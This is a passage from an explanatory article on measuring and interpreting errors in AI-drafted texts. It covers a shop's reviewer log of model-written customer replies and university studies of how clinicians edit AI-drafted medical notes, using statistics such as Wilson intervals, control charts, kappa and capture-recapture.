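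To estimate the failure rate for refund drafts in general, the team also replays ten requests drawn at random from the 72 that nobody flagged. The resulting drafts fail in 36 of 200 runs, or 18%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 90 requests gives 0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 18%, or about 27%. This is higher than the 20% in the notes. The difference may be due to chance, or reviewers may have let some wrong deadlines through.

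The 62% is also less precise than it would be if the 200 runs were independent, in which case the Wilson interval would be 55% to 68%. The runs come from only ten requests, which failed very different numbers of times out of 20: 20, 20, 19, 18, 16, 13, 9, 5, 3 and 1. An interval calculated from the ten separate rates is 36% to 88%, about four times as wide. A similar correction in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1. More runs of the same ten requests would barely narrow the interval. If there had been 40 flagged requests, running each five times would have cut the margin by about half with the same total of 200 runs.

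Current models also fail in this uneven way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times with each model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks, so all its failures were on the other 52.5%. If every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs, but in all 20 runs on only 17.6% of tasks, so its failures were spread over many more tasks.

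In the shop's log, the six requests that failed most often all concern sale goods, for which the drafts gave 30 days instead of 14. The team noticed this pattern in the flagged requests, so it cannot use the same requests to confirm it. More replays would not confirm it either, because they only show how often the drafts fail on the same inputs, and the team needs to know whether they also fail on new requests about sale goods. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on several different instances of each type of office task. Depending on the underlying model, one kind of agent completed at least one of ten instances for 33% to 55% of the task types, but it did not complete all ten for any type.

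So the team writes 40 new refund requests, 20 about sale goods and 20 about full-price goods. The model gets the deadline wrong in 15 of the sale requests (a Wilson interval of 53% to 89%) and one of the full-price requests. The wrong deadline is a stable failure on requests about sale goods, and the instructions on sale returns are the first thing to revise. A before-and-after test would then have to show that the new instructions lower the error rate.

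### "Too formal"

The 24 notes on tone appear on 4% of the drafts. One reviewer, Ana, wrote 21 of them, on 17.5% of her drafts, while her four colleagues together wrote the other three, on 0.6% of theirs.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that Ana simply received stiffer drafts. Many organisations don't assign drafts at random, though. If Ana had handled every complaint, and the model were stiffest when replying to complaints, the same counts could have come from the drafts. A regression model with a term for the reviewer can allow for differences in what people receive:

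logit P(note) = *a* + *b* · (input type) + *u*(reviewer)

The logit of a probability P is the logarithm of its odds, log(P/(1 − P)). The constant *a* is the logit for an ordinary request and an average reviewer, *b* is the shift for another type of request, such as a complaint, and *u* is the shift for each reviewer. The software usually treats the *u* values as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and pulls the estimates of *u* for reviewers with few drafts towards zero.

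Leaving input type aside, the log odds are about −1.6 for Ana and −5.1 for her colleagues, so her odds of writing this note are about 34 times theirs. For the refund deadline, the same model would estimate a *b* close to zero for every reviewer. The estimate of *b* is only useful if different reviewers see the same types of request. If Ana handled all the complaints, no calculation could separate her effect from the effect of complaints. With only five reviewers, the width of the bell curve is little more than a guess, so a plain table of notes per reviewer and request type should always accompany the model.

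In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgement into three types. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, illustrates them. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, such as one judge passing longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when underwriters price the same policy differently. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

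The equation includes only level noise, as *u*. Detecting pattern noise requires another term for each combination of reviewer and input type. Fifteen of Ana's 21 notes are on replies to complaints, which make up a quarter of her drafts. She objects to half of these replies and to 7% of her other drafts. She may be applying her own standard to complaints. Measuring occasion noise requires showing a reviewer the same draft twice. Three weeks later, the team puts ten drafts that Ana had called too formal back into her queue without comment, and she objects to seven.

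The share of variation in judgements that is noise depends on the task. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating is related to the employee's performance. Checking a refund deadline against a written policy leaves far less room for noise, and judging tone probably falls in between.

The team then has Ana and a colleague each read 40 drafts that the other had reviewed. Ana marks seven of his as too formal, close to her usual rate. He marks none of hers, including eight that she had marked. The objection depends on the reviewer, not the drafts, but this doesn't show that Ana is wrong, since she could be the only one who has read the style guide. Adding unlabeled control drafts written by professionals to the queue would provide another test. The head of customer service reads the ten drafts from the repeat test and considers eight acceptable, so most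 of Ana's edits were preferential. The shop leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a definition of "too formal", with two examples, to its style guide.

### The customer's name

All seven notes about a wrong customer name come from week 4. If seven errors fell at random over six equally busy weeks, the chance that all seven landed in the same week would be (1/6)⁶, or one in 46,656.

That calculation works afterwards, when the whole log is available. A control chart does a similar job as the weeks go by. It plots the error rate for each week, with a line at the average and limits on either side. For proportions, the formula in ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from an NHS trust in London, is

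*p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*)

where *p̄* is the average rate over all the weeks and *n* the number of drafts in each. Here *p̄* is 7/600, or 1.2%, and *n* is 100, so the upper limit is 4.4%. The lower limit would be negative, so it becomes zero. Week 4, at 7%, is well above the upper limit.

The limit is rough when errors are this rare. With a constant rate of 1.2%, about one week in 155 would exceed 4.4% by chance, compared with the one in 740 that the bell curve predicts. The average also includes the suspicious week. A longer run of ordinary weeks would give a better baseline.

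The team finds that on the Monday of week 4, a developer changed the form that supplies the model with customer details, putting the recipient's name where the buyer's had been. All seven errors were on gifts. When the team replays the seven requests in the old format, every draft has the right name. The model had copied the name it received, so the remedy is to correct the form. Because reviewers may have missed other cases, the shop also compares the names in all 100 replies from week 4 with the order records.

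Walter Shewhart, the engineer who invented control charts, distinguished two kinds of variation, which W. Edwards Deming later attributed to common and special causes. Common causes are always present in a process, while a special cause, such as the altered form, comes from outside the normal process. IBM's *p Chart* describes the control limits as the range of variation to expect when only common causes are present.

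A control chart shows whether a rate has changed, not whether it is acceptable. In the example in ELFT's guide, 67% of the items are defective, and even a day with 80% defective would stay within the limits. The wrong refund deadlines give no signal either, because with 15 refund drafts a week and an average rate of 20%, it would take eight wrong deadlines in a week to cross the limit. In control-chart terms, a stable failure mode is a common cause, and waiting for a signal would mean leaving it in place indefinitely. The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* makes the related point that improving a stable process requires a fundamental change to it.

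### Why correcting every chance error makes things worse

Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes two mistakes that Shewhart identified: treating a common cause of variation as special, and the reverse. Shraim calls the first mistake tampering. Deming held that even a stable process produces some faulty items, and that changing the process in response to one of them only leads to more.

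He demonstrated this with a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel towards a target and marks where it stops. Leaving the funnel over the target produces a stable scatter. The alternative is to move the funnel after each drop by the distance of the last miss, in the opposite direction. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, summarises the result of these adjustments as a stable system with a larger variance.

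If one drop has a chance deviation of *e*₁, the funnel then moves by −*e*₁, and the next marble lands at *e*₂ − *e*₁, where *e*₂ is its own chance deviation. If the two deviations are independent and each has variance σ², the second marble's position has variance 2σ². The correction doubles the variance because the first deviation gave no information about the second.

The same thing can happen to a prompt. Suppose the shop wants replies of about 120 words, and their length varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 words. If an editor lowers the target by 20 words after a 140-word reply, then raises it again after a short one, the standard deviation will increase to about 28 words. The arithmetic is less neat for errors that are either present or absent, but adding an instruction after each one carries a similar risk, because the instruction stays in the prompt even if the error was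 a one-off.

Shraim had students try a version of this with a catapult. The shots varied most when the students adjusted the catapult as they saw fit to hit a mark at 80 inches. They varied considerably less when the students left the settings alone between shots and improved their method by keeping the catapult from moving and holding it the same way each time. This was a classroom demonstration, and the students may have improved with practice.

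Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that the funnel is a poor guide to continuous production, where engineers have adjusted processes towards a target for decades with excellent results. The funnel experiment and Macgregor's objection can both be right, because the effect of adjustment depends on the correlation *r* between successive deviations. Full correction gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − *r*), which is less than σ² whenever *r* is above one half. Adjustment therefore helps when one deviation is a good guide to the next. The wrong names met this condition because the altered form affected every gift order until someone repaired it, whereas chance errors in separately generated drafts do not.

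### Forty categories and a bad week

Charting every category will eventually produce a false alarm. Suppose the shop has a busier sales desk whose log has 40 categories, each averaging two notes a week, and the underlying rates are constant. If the counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for chance events at a constant rate, a given category has a 1.7% chance of reaching six notes in a given week. With 40 independent categories, the chance that at least one reaches six is 1 − 0.983⁴⁰, or about 49%. A manager who acts every Monday on any category that reached six would be responding to chance variation in about half the weeks of the year.

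Raising the threshold to eight notes lowers the chance of a false alarm in any week to about 4%, but it also misses real problems. A category whose true average has doubled to four notes reaches six in 21% of weeks, but eight in only 5%.

It is often better to keep the lower threshold and, when a category crosses it, check only that category again the following week. If the category's true average hasn't changed, it has only a 1.7% chance of reaching six again. But a second crossing is far from certain even if the average has doubled, so a replay or a closer look at the inputs may be quicker than waiting.

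The clustering of wrong names in one week is unlikely to be a coincidence, even if it was the most striking pattern among 40 categories. The chance that at least one category with seven notes would have them all in the same week is at most 40 in 46,656, or about one in 1,200. The team should make the same allowance when it searches for unusual combinations of reviewer and category, since five reviewers and 40 categories give 200 combinations that could look unusual by chance.

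### The invented phone number

In week 2, a customer asked for the phone number of one of the shop's branches, and the draft gave a number that did not belong to the shop. The team replayed the request 50 times and did not see another invented number.

If each run had a 5.8% chance of producing one, 50 clean runs in a row would still happen 5% of the time, so rates up to 5.8% remain plausible for this request. The upper limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*. A two-sided Wilson interval is slightly more cautious and puts the limit at 7.1%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which put one scenario to several models 30 times under each condition, gives an upper limit of 11.4% for behaviours that never appeared. It warns that its intervals cover only the variation within each condition and support no conclusions about other scenarios. Likewise, the shop's 50 replays show nothing about requests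 for other branches' numbers.

The clean replays don't establish that the model won't invent a phone number again, because some hallucinations do repeat. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) offers the maxim "Hallucinations rarely repeat," but this is not a safe general rule. Many of the invented package names in the test that IT Brew described came back in every rerun, and 33 of the 270 prompts in *Refusing the Impossible* led at least 16 of 17 models to make something up. In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, Joseph Spracklen explains that a model can reach a point where no possible continuation leads to a real package name and, unable to express uncertainty, it invents one. A request for a phone number that isn't in the input could have the same effect.

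One of the 150 drafts that gave a phone number contained an invented one, a rate of 0.7% with a Wilson interval from 0.1% to 3.7%. At the shop's current volume, about 1,300 drafts a year will give a phone number, so reviewers can expect to correct between two and 48 invented ones. The interval is too wide to say whether this is a stable failure mode, but an automatic check is worth adding either way. A customer who calls a stranger to sort out a payment could lose a lot of money, and a program can easily compare every phone number in a draft with the shop's own list.

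### Errors that nobody noted

The log contains only errors that reviewers caught. To estimate how many they missed, the shop can use capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. The ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are already marked.

Two reviewers separately read the same 50 refund drafts, which neither has seen before. One finds 12 wrong deadlines and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The first reviewer finds 8 of the second's 10, which suggests that she catches about 80% of the errors. If her 12 are 80% of the total, there are 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 errors. Together the reviewers find 14, so they probably both miss the same one. On average, each catches 11 of the 15, or 73%.

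If the whole team catches 73% of wrong deadlines, the 20% in the notes corresponds to a true rate of about 27%, which matches the weighted replays. Real data would seldom agree this closely. A catch rate from so few errors is very uncertain. For example, eight out of ten has a Wilson interval of 49% to 94%. The range is still wide with 30 known errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives an example in which a detector that finds 88% of 30 cases has an interval of 72% to 96%.

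The method's most important assumption is independence, which *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines as meaning that one searcher finding an item does not affect the other's chance of finding it. The assumption fails if reviewers compare notes as they work. It also fails if some errors are harder to spot than others, because both reviewers find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the 50 drafts contain ten more wrong deadlines that neither reviewer would recognise, because both have misread the same clause of the returns policy. The counts are still 12, ten and eight, and the estimate is still 15, but the true total is 25. Hard errors usually make the estimate too low in this way. The estimate is too high if the reviewers look for different things, for example if one checks dates and the other checks tone, because they then share few findings.

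Both reviewers also have to read all the drafts. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* analyses a search by two authors for papers to include in a literature survey. It finds that Chapman's version of the formula, commonly used for small samples, is a good approximation when both authors search the whole collection, but not when each stops after a set number of finds. Chapman's version gives 13 × 11 / 9 − 1 = 14.9 here. Finally, every finding has to be a real error, and the shop has to match the two lists correctly. If one reviewer raises three false alarms, the estimate goes up even though the drafts are no worse.

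*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) stresses that the calculation needs separate counts of what each inspector alone found and what both found, in this case four, two and eight. An ordinary log lacks these counts because only one person reads each draft. A second reviewer has to read some of the drafts, and a sample of 50 is enough to show whether reviewers miss a quarter of the errors or most of them.

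### Deciding what to do

The number of errors that reach customers in a year is roughly

drafts that could contain the error × true error rate × (1 − share caught).

For the refund deadline, this is 780 × 27% × 27%, or about 57. The shop has not measured the catch rates for names and phone numbers, so the table uses assumed rates. The rate for names is 73%, the same as for deadlines. The rate for phone numbers is 50%, because a made-up number looks like a real one.

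| Error | Rate | Drafts a year | Share caught | Errors reaching customers | Harm from one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund deadline | 27% of refund drafts | 780 | 73% | About 57 a year | Moderate: a late return and a dispute | Redesign the prompt for sale goods, then test it |
| "Too formal" | 4% noted, mostly by preference | 5,200 | Not applicable | Few or none | Slight | Define the house style and leave the prompt alone |
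| Wrong customer name | 7% noted in week 4, none in other weeks | 5,200 | 73% assumed | Two or three from week 4 | Moderate: may reveal who received a gift | Repair the form and search that week's replies |
| Invented phone number | 0.7% noted, possibly 3.7% | 1,300 | 50% assumed | About 9 a year, possibly 48 | Severe | Check every number automatically |

The complaint with the most notes needs no change to the model, while the one with a single note justifies a permanent check. A single combined score would hide this difference. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for AI agents, also keeps its measures separate. It recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins, and adding repeat runs where results vary or mistakes have more serious consequences. Setting the limits first keeps a team from accepting 57 wrong deadlines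 a year just because that is the number it found.

The share of errors that reviewers catch deserves more attention than it usually gets. At the present rate, reviewers will note about 156 wrong deadlines a year. About 57 more will get through if reviewers catch 73% of the errors, and about 156 more if they catch only half.

If new instructions fail to lower the rate, the shop can have people write replies to refund requests for sale goods from scratch and keep using the model for everything else. The log has 28 such requests out of 90 refund requests, and replies to them make up fewer than 5% of all drafts. Judging by the test on new requests, this change would prevent nearly nine in ten of the model's wrong deadlines.

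## Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted medical notes

Unlike the shop in the example, a hospital usually doesn't assign drafts at random or require a note with every correction. It has the draft, the signed medical note and the differences between them. A research group at the University of California, Irvine, published several studies of those differences in 2026.

The drafting tools record a visit, transcribe it and use a language model to write up to four sections: the patient's history, the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan, which gives the clinician's diagnosis and the next steps. The clinician chooses which sections to put in the record, edits them and signs. Most of these tools cannot access the patient's chart, so their drafts can draw only on what people said during the visit.

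### From two texts to 713 edits

Guo and colleagues sampled 200 edited notes from September 2024 to August 2025 for their content analysis. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used tools from two unnamed vendors, A and B. They used quotas to ensure that the sample included every specialty and similar numbers of notes from each vendor.

A program compared each draft with the final text word by word, using the Myers algorithm, which looks for the shortest series of insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. It found 1,804 changes. Rewriting one sentence can easily produce five changes, so the researchers grouped neighbouring changes into 713 edit units, each the smallest run of sentences that contained the whole change. Two researchers read units until they reached saturation, after about 70 notes. The team settled on 11 codes and allowed several per unit.

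Edits to procedures, tests and lab orders appeared in 40.0% of the units, edits to symptoms in 30.3%, to medication in 27.3% and to diagnoses in 25.9%. Swaps between everyday and medical terms appeared in 7.2%. Guo and colleagues then grouped the edits into five recurring types.

| Type of edit | Draft | Final note |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting details | A past hospitalisation | An emergency department visit |
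| Adding specialty detail | General description of a hand problem | Measured findings for each finger |
| Changing certainty | "no retinal or optic nerve disease" | "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease" |
| Using chart language | "she's doing okay" | "patient reports stable condition" |
| Reorganising | Long paragraphs | Bullet lists and numbered plans |

The types describe how the text changed, and some examples could fit under a different type. One clinician replaced "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc", which the researchers treat as a change of language. But the two phrases can describe different findings, so the clinician may have been correcting a factual error. Another replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis (an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle) with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. The researchers give this as an example of changed certainty,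 although the diagnosis changed too.

### What a kappa of 0.568 means for the counts

Eight people coded the edits, so the counts depend partly on how similarly they understood the codes. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each applied the code at random at their usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The correction for chance matters most for rare codes. Two coders who each mark a random 4% of the units will agree on about 92% of all units, because both leave most units unmarked.

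Guo and colleagues calculated kappa for every code and each of the 28 possible pairs of coders. The average was 0.568, which they call moderate. To see what this means for the counts, suppose every code had exactly this kappa and both coders in a pair used each code as often as it appears in the final results.

| Code | Units each coder marks | Agreement across all 713 | Both mark | At least one marks |
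|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 285 | 79% | 211 | 359 |
| Medication | 195 | 83% | 134 | 256 |
| Diagnosis | 185 | 83% | 126 | 244 |
| Certainty | 29 | 97% | 17 | 41 |

The coders agree on 97% of the units for certainty, but only 17 of the 29 units that each coder marks are the same. The ranking of medication and diagnosis is also unreliable, because their counts differ by only ten, while under either code each coder would mark about 60 units that the other did not. The gap between orders and certainty is far too large for such disagreement to explain.

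The kappas for individual codes probably vary widely. The average weights every code equally, so the code for empathy and politeness, which has 22 units, affects it as much as the code for orders. A corrected name is presumably easier to recognise than a change of tone, but the average doesn't show how much easier.

The team also resolved disagreements by discussion, so the published counts should be more reliable than one coder's, but a second team might resolve the same disagreements differently. A hospital that repeats the exercise a year later to see whether edits have fallen should therefore have the same people code both years' notes, mixed together and without dates.

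### Shares of edits and rates of error

Like the 4.1% for edits to certainty, these percentages are shares of edits, not error rates. They also depend on one another. If an update to the tool prevented 200 of the edits to orders, none of which involved medication, the share of medication edits would rise from 27.3% to 38.0% (195 of 513), even though clinicians would be making the same number of them.

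To measure an error rate, someone must judge a sample of drafts that includes unedited ones. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an ambient listening tool for 7,545 notes over two months. The organisers asked each physician to assess the drafts from two days of visits. Of 356 assessed drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% included something from the conversation by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person. The physicians thought that 5.3% contained an error that could do serious harm if left uncorrected.

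These rates also have weaknesses. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer drafts than the organisers requested. They judged drafts about their own visits from memory, usually on the same day, and could have missed invented details that sounded right.

The pilot also suggests that many edits have little to do with errors. Physicians changed something in 85% of the 960 notes with vendor figures. In the separate sample of 356, 68% of drafts got full marks, meaning the physician saw no errors or only negligible ones. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes despite seeing no more than negligible errors in the draft on these measures.

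An error rate depends as much on what counts as an error as on which notes are sampled. *One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of three commercial tools on the same 142 consultations. Repeated searches of 565 notes found 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to check. Two AI models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. At least one of these verified errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes, but under other standards the figure for sampled notes ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital that compares its own error rate with a published one therefore needs to know how each was measured.

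### Medication edits and the two vendors

Of the edits to vendor A's drafts, 32.2% involved medication, compared with 22.1% for vendor B's. A hospital choosing between the tools might conclude that A is worse at medication. If all 713 edits were independent, the ten-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 16.6 points.

But the tools served different specialties. Rheumatology supplied 20 of vendor A's 109 notes and 2 of vendor B's 91. Vendor B had more notes from orthopaedic surgery (14, compared with 1 for vendor A) and geriatric medicine (15, compared with none). Rheumatologists manage long courses of drug treatment, so medication may well come up more often in their notes.

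Suppose, using invented rates, that 50% of edits in rheumatology, 10% in orthopaedic surgery and 25% everywhere else involve medication for both tools, and that every note has the same number of edits. Vendor A's overall share would then be 29.4% and vendor B's 23.2%, so the mix of specialties alone would produce about six of the ten points.

The edits are not independent either, because each clinician made about ten of them and some clinicians may habitually add doses. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of edits per clinician and ρ is the correlation between edits by the same person. The researchers do not report ρ. If it were 0.2, the variance would be 2.75 times as large, and the interval for the gap would include zero, running from about −1 to 21 points, even before adjusting for medication having the largest gap of the 11 codes.

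The sample also doesn't allow a comparison of the tools within one clinician's work, because none of the 73 clinicians appears under both vendors (35 are under vendor A and 38 under vendor B). In the shop's log, every reviewer saw every type of request, so a model with a term for each reviewer could separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the request type. Here, any comparison of the tools also compares two different groups of clinicians.

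Finally, the result depends on the denominator. Vendor A drafted 87 assessment and plan sections and vendor B drafted 48. Dividing each vendor's medication edits by its number of these sections gives 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, which makes B look slightly worse. But some medication edits were in other sections, so this denominator is wrong too. The right one would be the number of statements about medication in the drafts, which nobody counted.

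Guo and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare vendors. A fair comparison would assign the tools to visits at random, or run the same recordings through both, as the audit in *One note in three* did with its three products.

### How much depends on who is editing

Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some of this variation reflects specialty. The median was 8.3% for family practice notes and 34.4% for otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) notes, although there were only 21 otolaryngology notes.

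*From Conversation to Chart* (2026) was the Irvine group's first quantitative study of its edits. According to the summary in Guo and colleagues' interview study, clinicians edited most notes before signing them, and edited the assessment and plan most heavily. The amount of editing varied by section, specialty and the clinician's style. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, add that the vendor was not a significant factor in *From Conversation to Chart*.

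*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, covers 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians, all using Abridge's tool. It counts everyday and clinical terms with a dictionary of 71,386 paired expressions. Clinicians deleted the most everyday terms per section from the history (18.75, against 13.24 from the plan) and the largest proportion of them from the results (73.1%). A hospital looking for the section that causes the most work could therefore choose the plan if it measures edit intensity, the history if it counts deleted terms, or the results if it measures the proportion deleted.

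Clinicians seem mainly to shorten AI-drafted notes, judging by the totals Cho and colleagues report. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%, so the final notes had slightly more everyday terms per clinical term than the drafts did. Cho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clinicians move drafts from conversational towards clinical language. Direct swaps, such as replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", accounted for only about 1.2% of the deleted everyday terms. A tool that made these swaps automatically would save clinicians very little editing.

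The researchers used an algorithm to sort the 207 clinicians who had contributed more than ten sections into three groups. The 175 moderate editors removed an average of 16.5 more everyday terms than they added, and the 28 heavy editors removed an average of 133 more. The remaining four clinicians changed nothing in any section. The differences between the groups are large, but the number of groups is little evidence that there are three distinct types of clinician. The researchers set the algorithm to find three groups, and it would have done so even if clinicians varied smoothly from light to heavy editing.

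The paper also reports statistically significant variation between clinicians (*p* < 0.001), but the test compared the four note sections, using one summary figure per clinician in each, so it did not test whether individual clinicians differ. A second test found no significant difference between groups of specialties (*p* = 0.083), and the researchers infer that personal style matters more than specialty. This is plausible given the spread among clinicians, but a non-significant result does not rule out an effect of specialty, and the study did not adjust for the kinds of patient each clinician saw.

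Heavy editors are the main concern when reading an edit log. The 28 heavy editors were 13.5% of the clinicians in the analysis, but if each person's average counts equally, together they removed more everyday terms per section than all 175 moderate editors (28 × 133 against 175 × 16.5). A total of all edits would therefore mostly reflect their preferences. Counting how many clinicians make a given edit at least once, as well as how often it occurs, gives a fairer picture. The four clinicians who changed nothing may have had good drafts or may have stopped reading them. Giving them unmarked drafts with known errors would show which explanation is right.

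### Hedging in 62,811 note sections

Guo and colleagues proposed that tools should use qualified language by default, based on the small set of certainty edits in the content analysis and on interviews with clinicians. Zhou and colleagues looked for the same tendency toward qualified language in 62,811 pairs of note sections. They compiled 536 expressions related to certainty, and three reviewers marked each as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. A program then counted these expressions in the passages clinicians had rewritten, before and after the change.

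When clinicians rewrote passages, they added hedging in 4,803 sections where those passages had none, and removed it in 3,135. By the researchers' score, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. Most shifts were therefore in the expected direction, but 42% were towards certainty, and a tool that hedged everything would create more work in those sections. Among specialties, dermatologists moved furthest towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists and urologists moved towards certainty on average. The most common single swap was from "likely" to "possibly" (71 cases), where the draft was already hedged.

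Even the overall shift may be partly due to length. In the 9,891 sections with a hedging expression before or after the edit, the rewritten text grew by 55%, from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80, while the number of hedging expressions grew by 49%. Hedging therefore became slightly less frequent, falling from about 5.5 expressions per 100 words to 5.3. The list has eight times as many expressions of uncertainty as of certainty, so longer passages tend to score as less certain. It also includes ordinary words such as "or" and "if", and the second most common swap was between these two.

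Zhou and colleagues also found a larger shift towards uncertainty for vendor B than for vendor A (an average score of 0.34 against 0.20, *p* < 0.001). They acknowledge that the vendors may have served different specialties and that they did not adjust for this. The scores come only from the 6,568 sections in which rewriting added or removed an expression of certainty or uncertainty (5,190 for vendor A and 1,378 for vendor B). With this many sections, chance is a poor explanation for the gap if the sections are independent, but a difference in specialties could still explain it.

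### Why clinicians edit

Clinicians can make the same edit for different reasons, so the Irvine group also asked them about their edits. In January and February 2026, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 users of the Abridge tool, half of them in primary care. Most had used it for more than 50 visits, so the sample included few people who had tried it and given up. The interviewers showed participants sample edits from the earlier research and asked why a clinician might make them.

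Of the 30 clinicians interviewed, 26 talked about making notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 about the level of detail their specialty needs, and 25 about billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence. Only 17 talked about correcting errors in the record. These figures count people, and someone who fixes a misheard drug name every day counts once, so correcting errors could still be the reason for most edits. Even so, the interviews show that the codes for content are a poor guide to causes, because clinicians may also change facts in a draft that has none wrong. In the content analysis, edits to clinical facts far outnumbered edits to style, but that doesn't necessarily mean the tool got many facts wrong.

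For example, before an insurer will approve an operation, a neurosurgeon sometimes has to record how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has had. If the draft leaves this unclear, the surgeon adds it. The content analysis would probably count this addition as an edit to treatment or medical history, just like the correction of a false statement.

The clinicians suggested many of the remedies in the following table.

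| Reason for the edit | Example from the interviews | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misheard | Misspelled names of uncommon drugs | Better audio and an updated drug list |
| It confused the speakers or picked up someone else | A nurse's question about another patient's chemotherapy entered the note | Better speaker recognition, or pausing the recording |
| The information was only in the chart | Earlier history that nobody repeated aloud | Access to the chart |
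| The draft went beyond the conversation | A diagnosis still awaiting tests appeared as confirmed | New instructions or a better model |
| The specialty needs more detail | "Fractured wrist" without the exact site or type of surgery | A template for the specialty |
| An insurer or billing rule requires it | Counselling and the options discussed | A checklist, with the facts supplied by the clinician |
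| The wording carries legal risk | "Low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" | An agreed policy on wording |
| The clinician prefers another style | Shorter notes with bullet points | Personal settings |

Fixing one cause of edits can make another worse. Several clinicians complained that drafts were too long, while others recorded symptoms the patient had denied having, which the draft had left out. An instruction to write less would help the first group but give the second more to add. Billing edits are riskier still, because a tool that learned from them to add the counselling that insurers pay for might add it to visits where no counselling took place. A checklist avoids this by listing what is missing and leaving the clinician to say whether it happened.

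Some clinicians had reduced their editing without any change to the tool. They described their examination aloud as they performed it, or summarised the plan for each problem at the end of the visit. Others used the tool only for the sections they trusted. Both habits lower the number of corrections over time, which a hospital could mistake for the effect of a new prompt. However, Guo and colleagues point out that speaking in medical terms for the tool may confuse the patient.

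### One edit, several possible remedies

In one draft from the content analysis by Guo and colleagues, the clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day. The original wording was presumably a speech recognition error, since Keppra doesn't come in pumps. In other drafts, though, there could be at least five explanations for why a clinician added "500 mg".

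- The clinician said the dose and the transcript has something else. The remedy is better speech recognition.
- The transcript has the right dose and the draft left it out. A change to the prompt may help.
- Nobody said the dose, because it was already in the chart. The tool needs access to the chart, or the clinician has to say the dose aloud.
- The patient named the wrong dose and the draft reported it faithfully. A new prompt would not help, but a tool with access to the chart could point out the conflict.
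- The clinician decided on the dose after the recording ended. The tool could not have known it, and there is nothing to repair.

The draft and the final note may be identical in all five cases, so someone has to look at the transcript and, for the first explanation, listen to the recording as well.

A hospital doesn't need to trace every edit to its cause. It could trace a random sample of 50 medication edits, with no more than two or three from any clinician so that one person's habits don't dominate. If 30 corrected mishearings, the 95% Wilson interval for their share would be 46% to 72%, or somewhat wider with several edits from the same person. That would be a good reason to work on the audio first. If most of the edits instead restored doses that were in the transcript but missing from the draft, the hospital should start with the prompt.

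## Eighteen prompt experiments on medical notes: which improvements were real

A hospital that traces its edits to the prompt still has to find out whether a new prompt produces fewer errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report 18 experiments, most of them on different ways of prompting a model to turn a transcript into a medical note. They worked for Tortus AI, a London company with its own drafting tool, and had built CREOLA, a platform where doctors label errors. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date, but it is still just as hard to tell whether a drop in errors came from a better prompt or from chance.

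### Counting errors sentence by sentence

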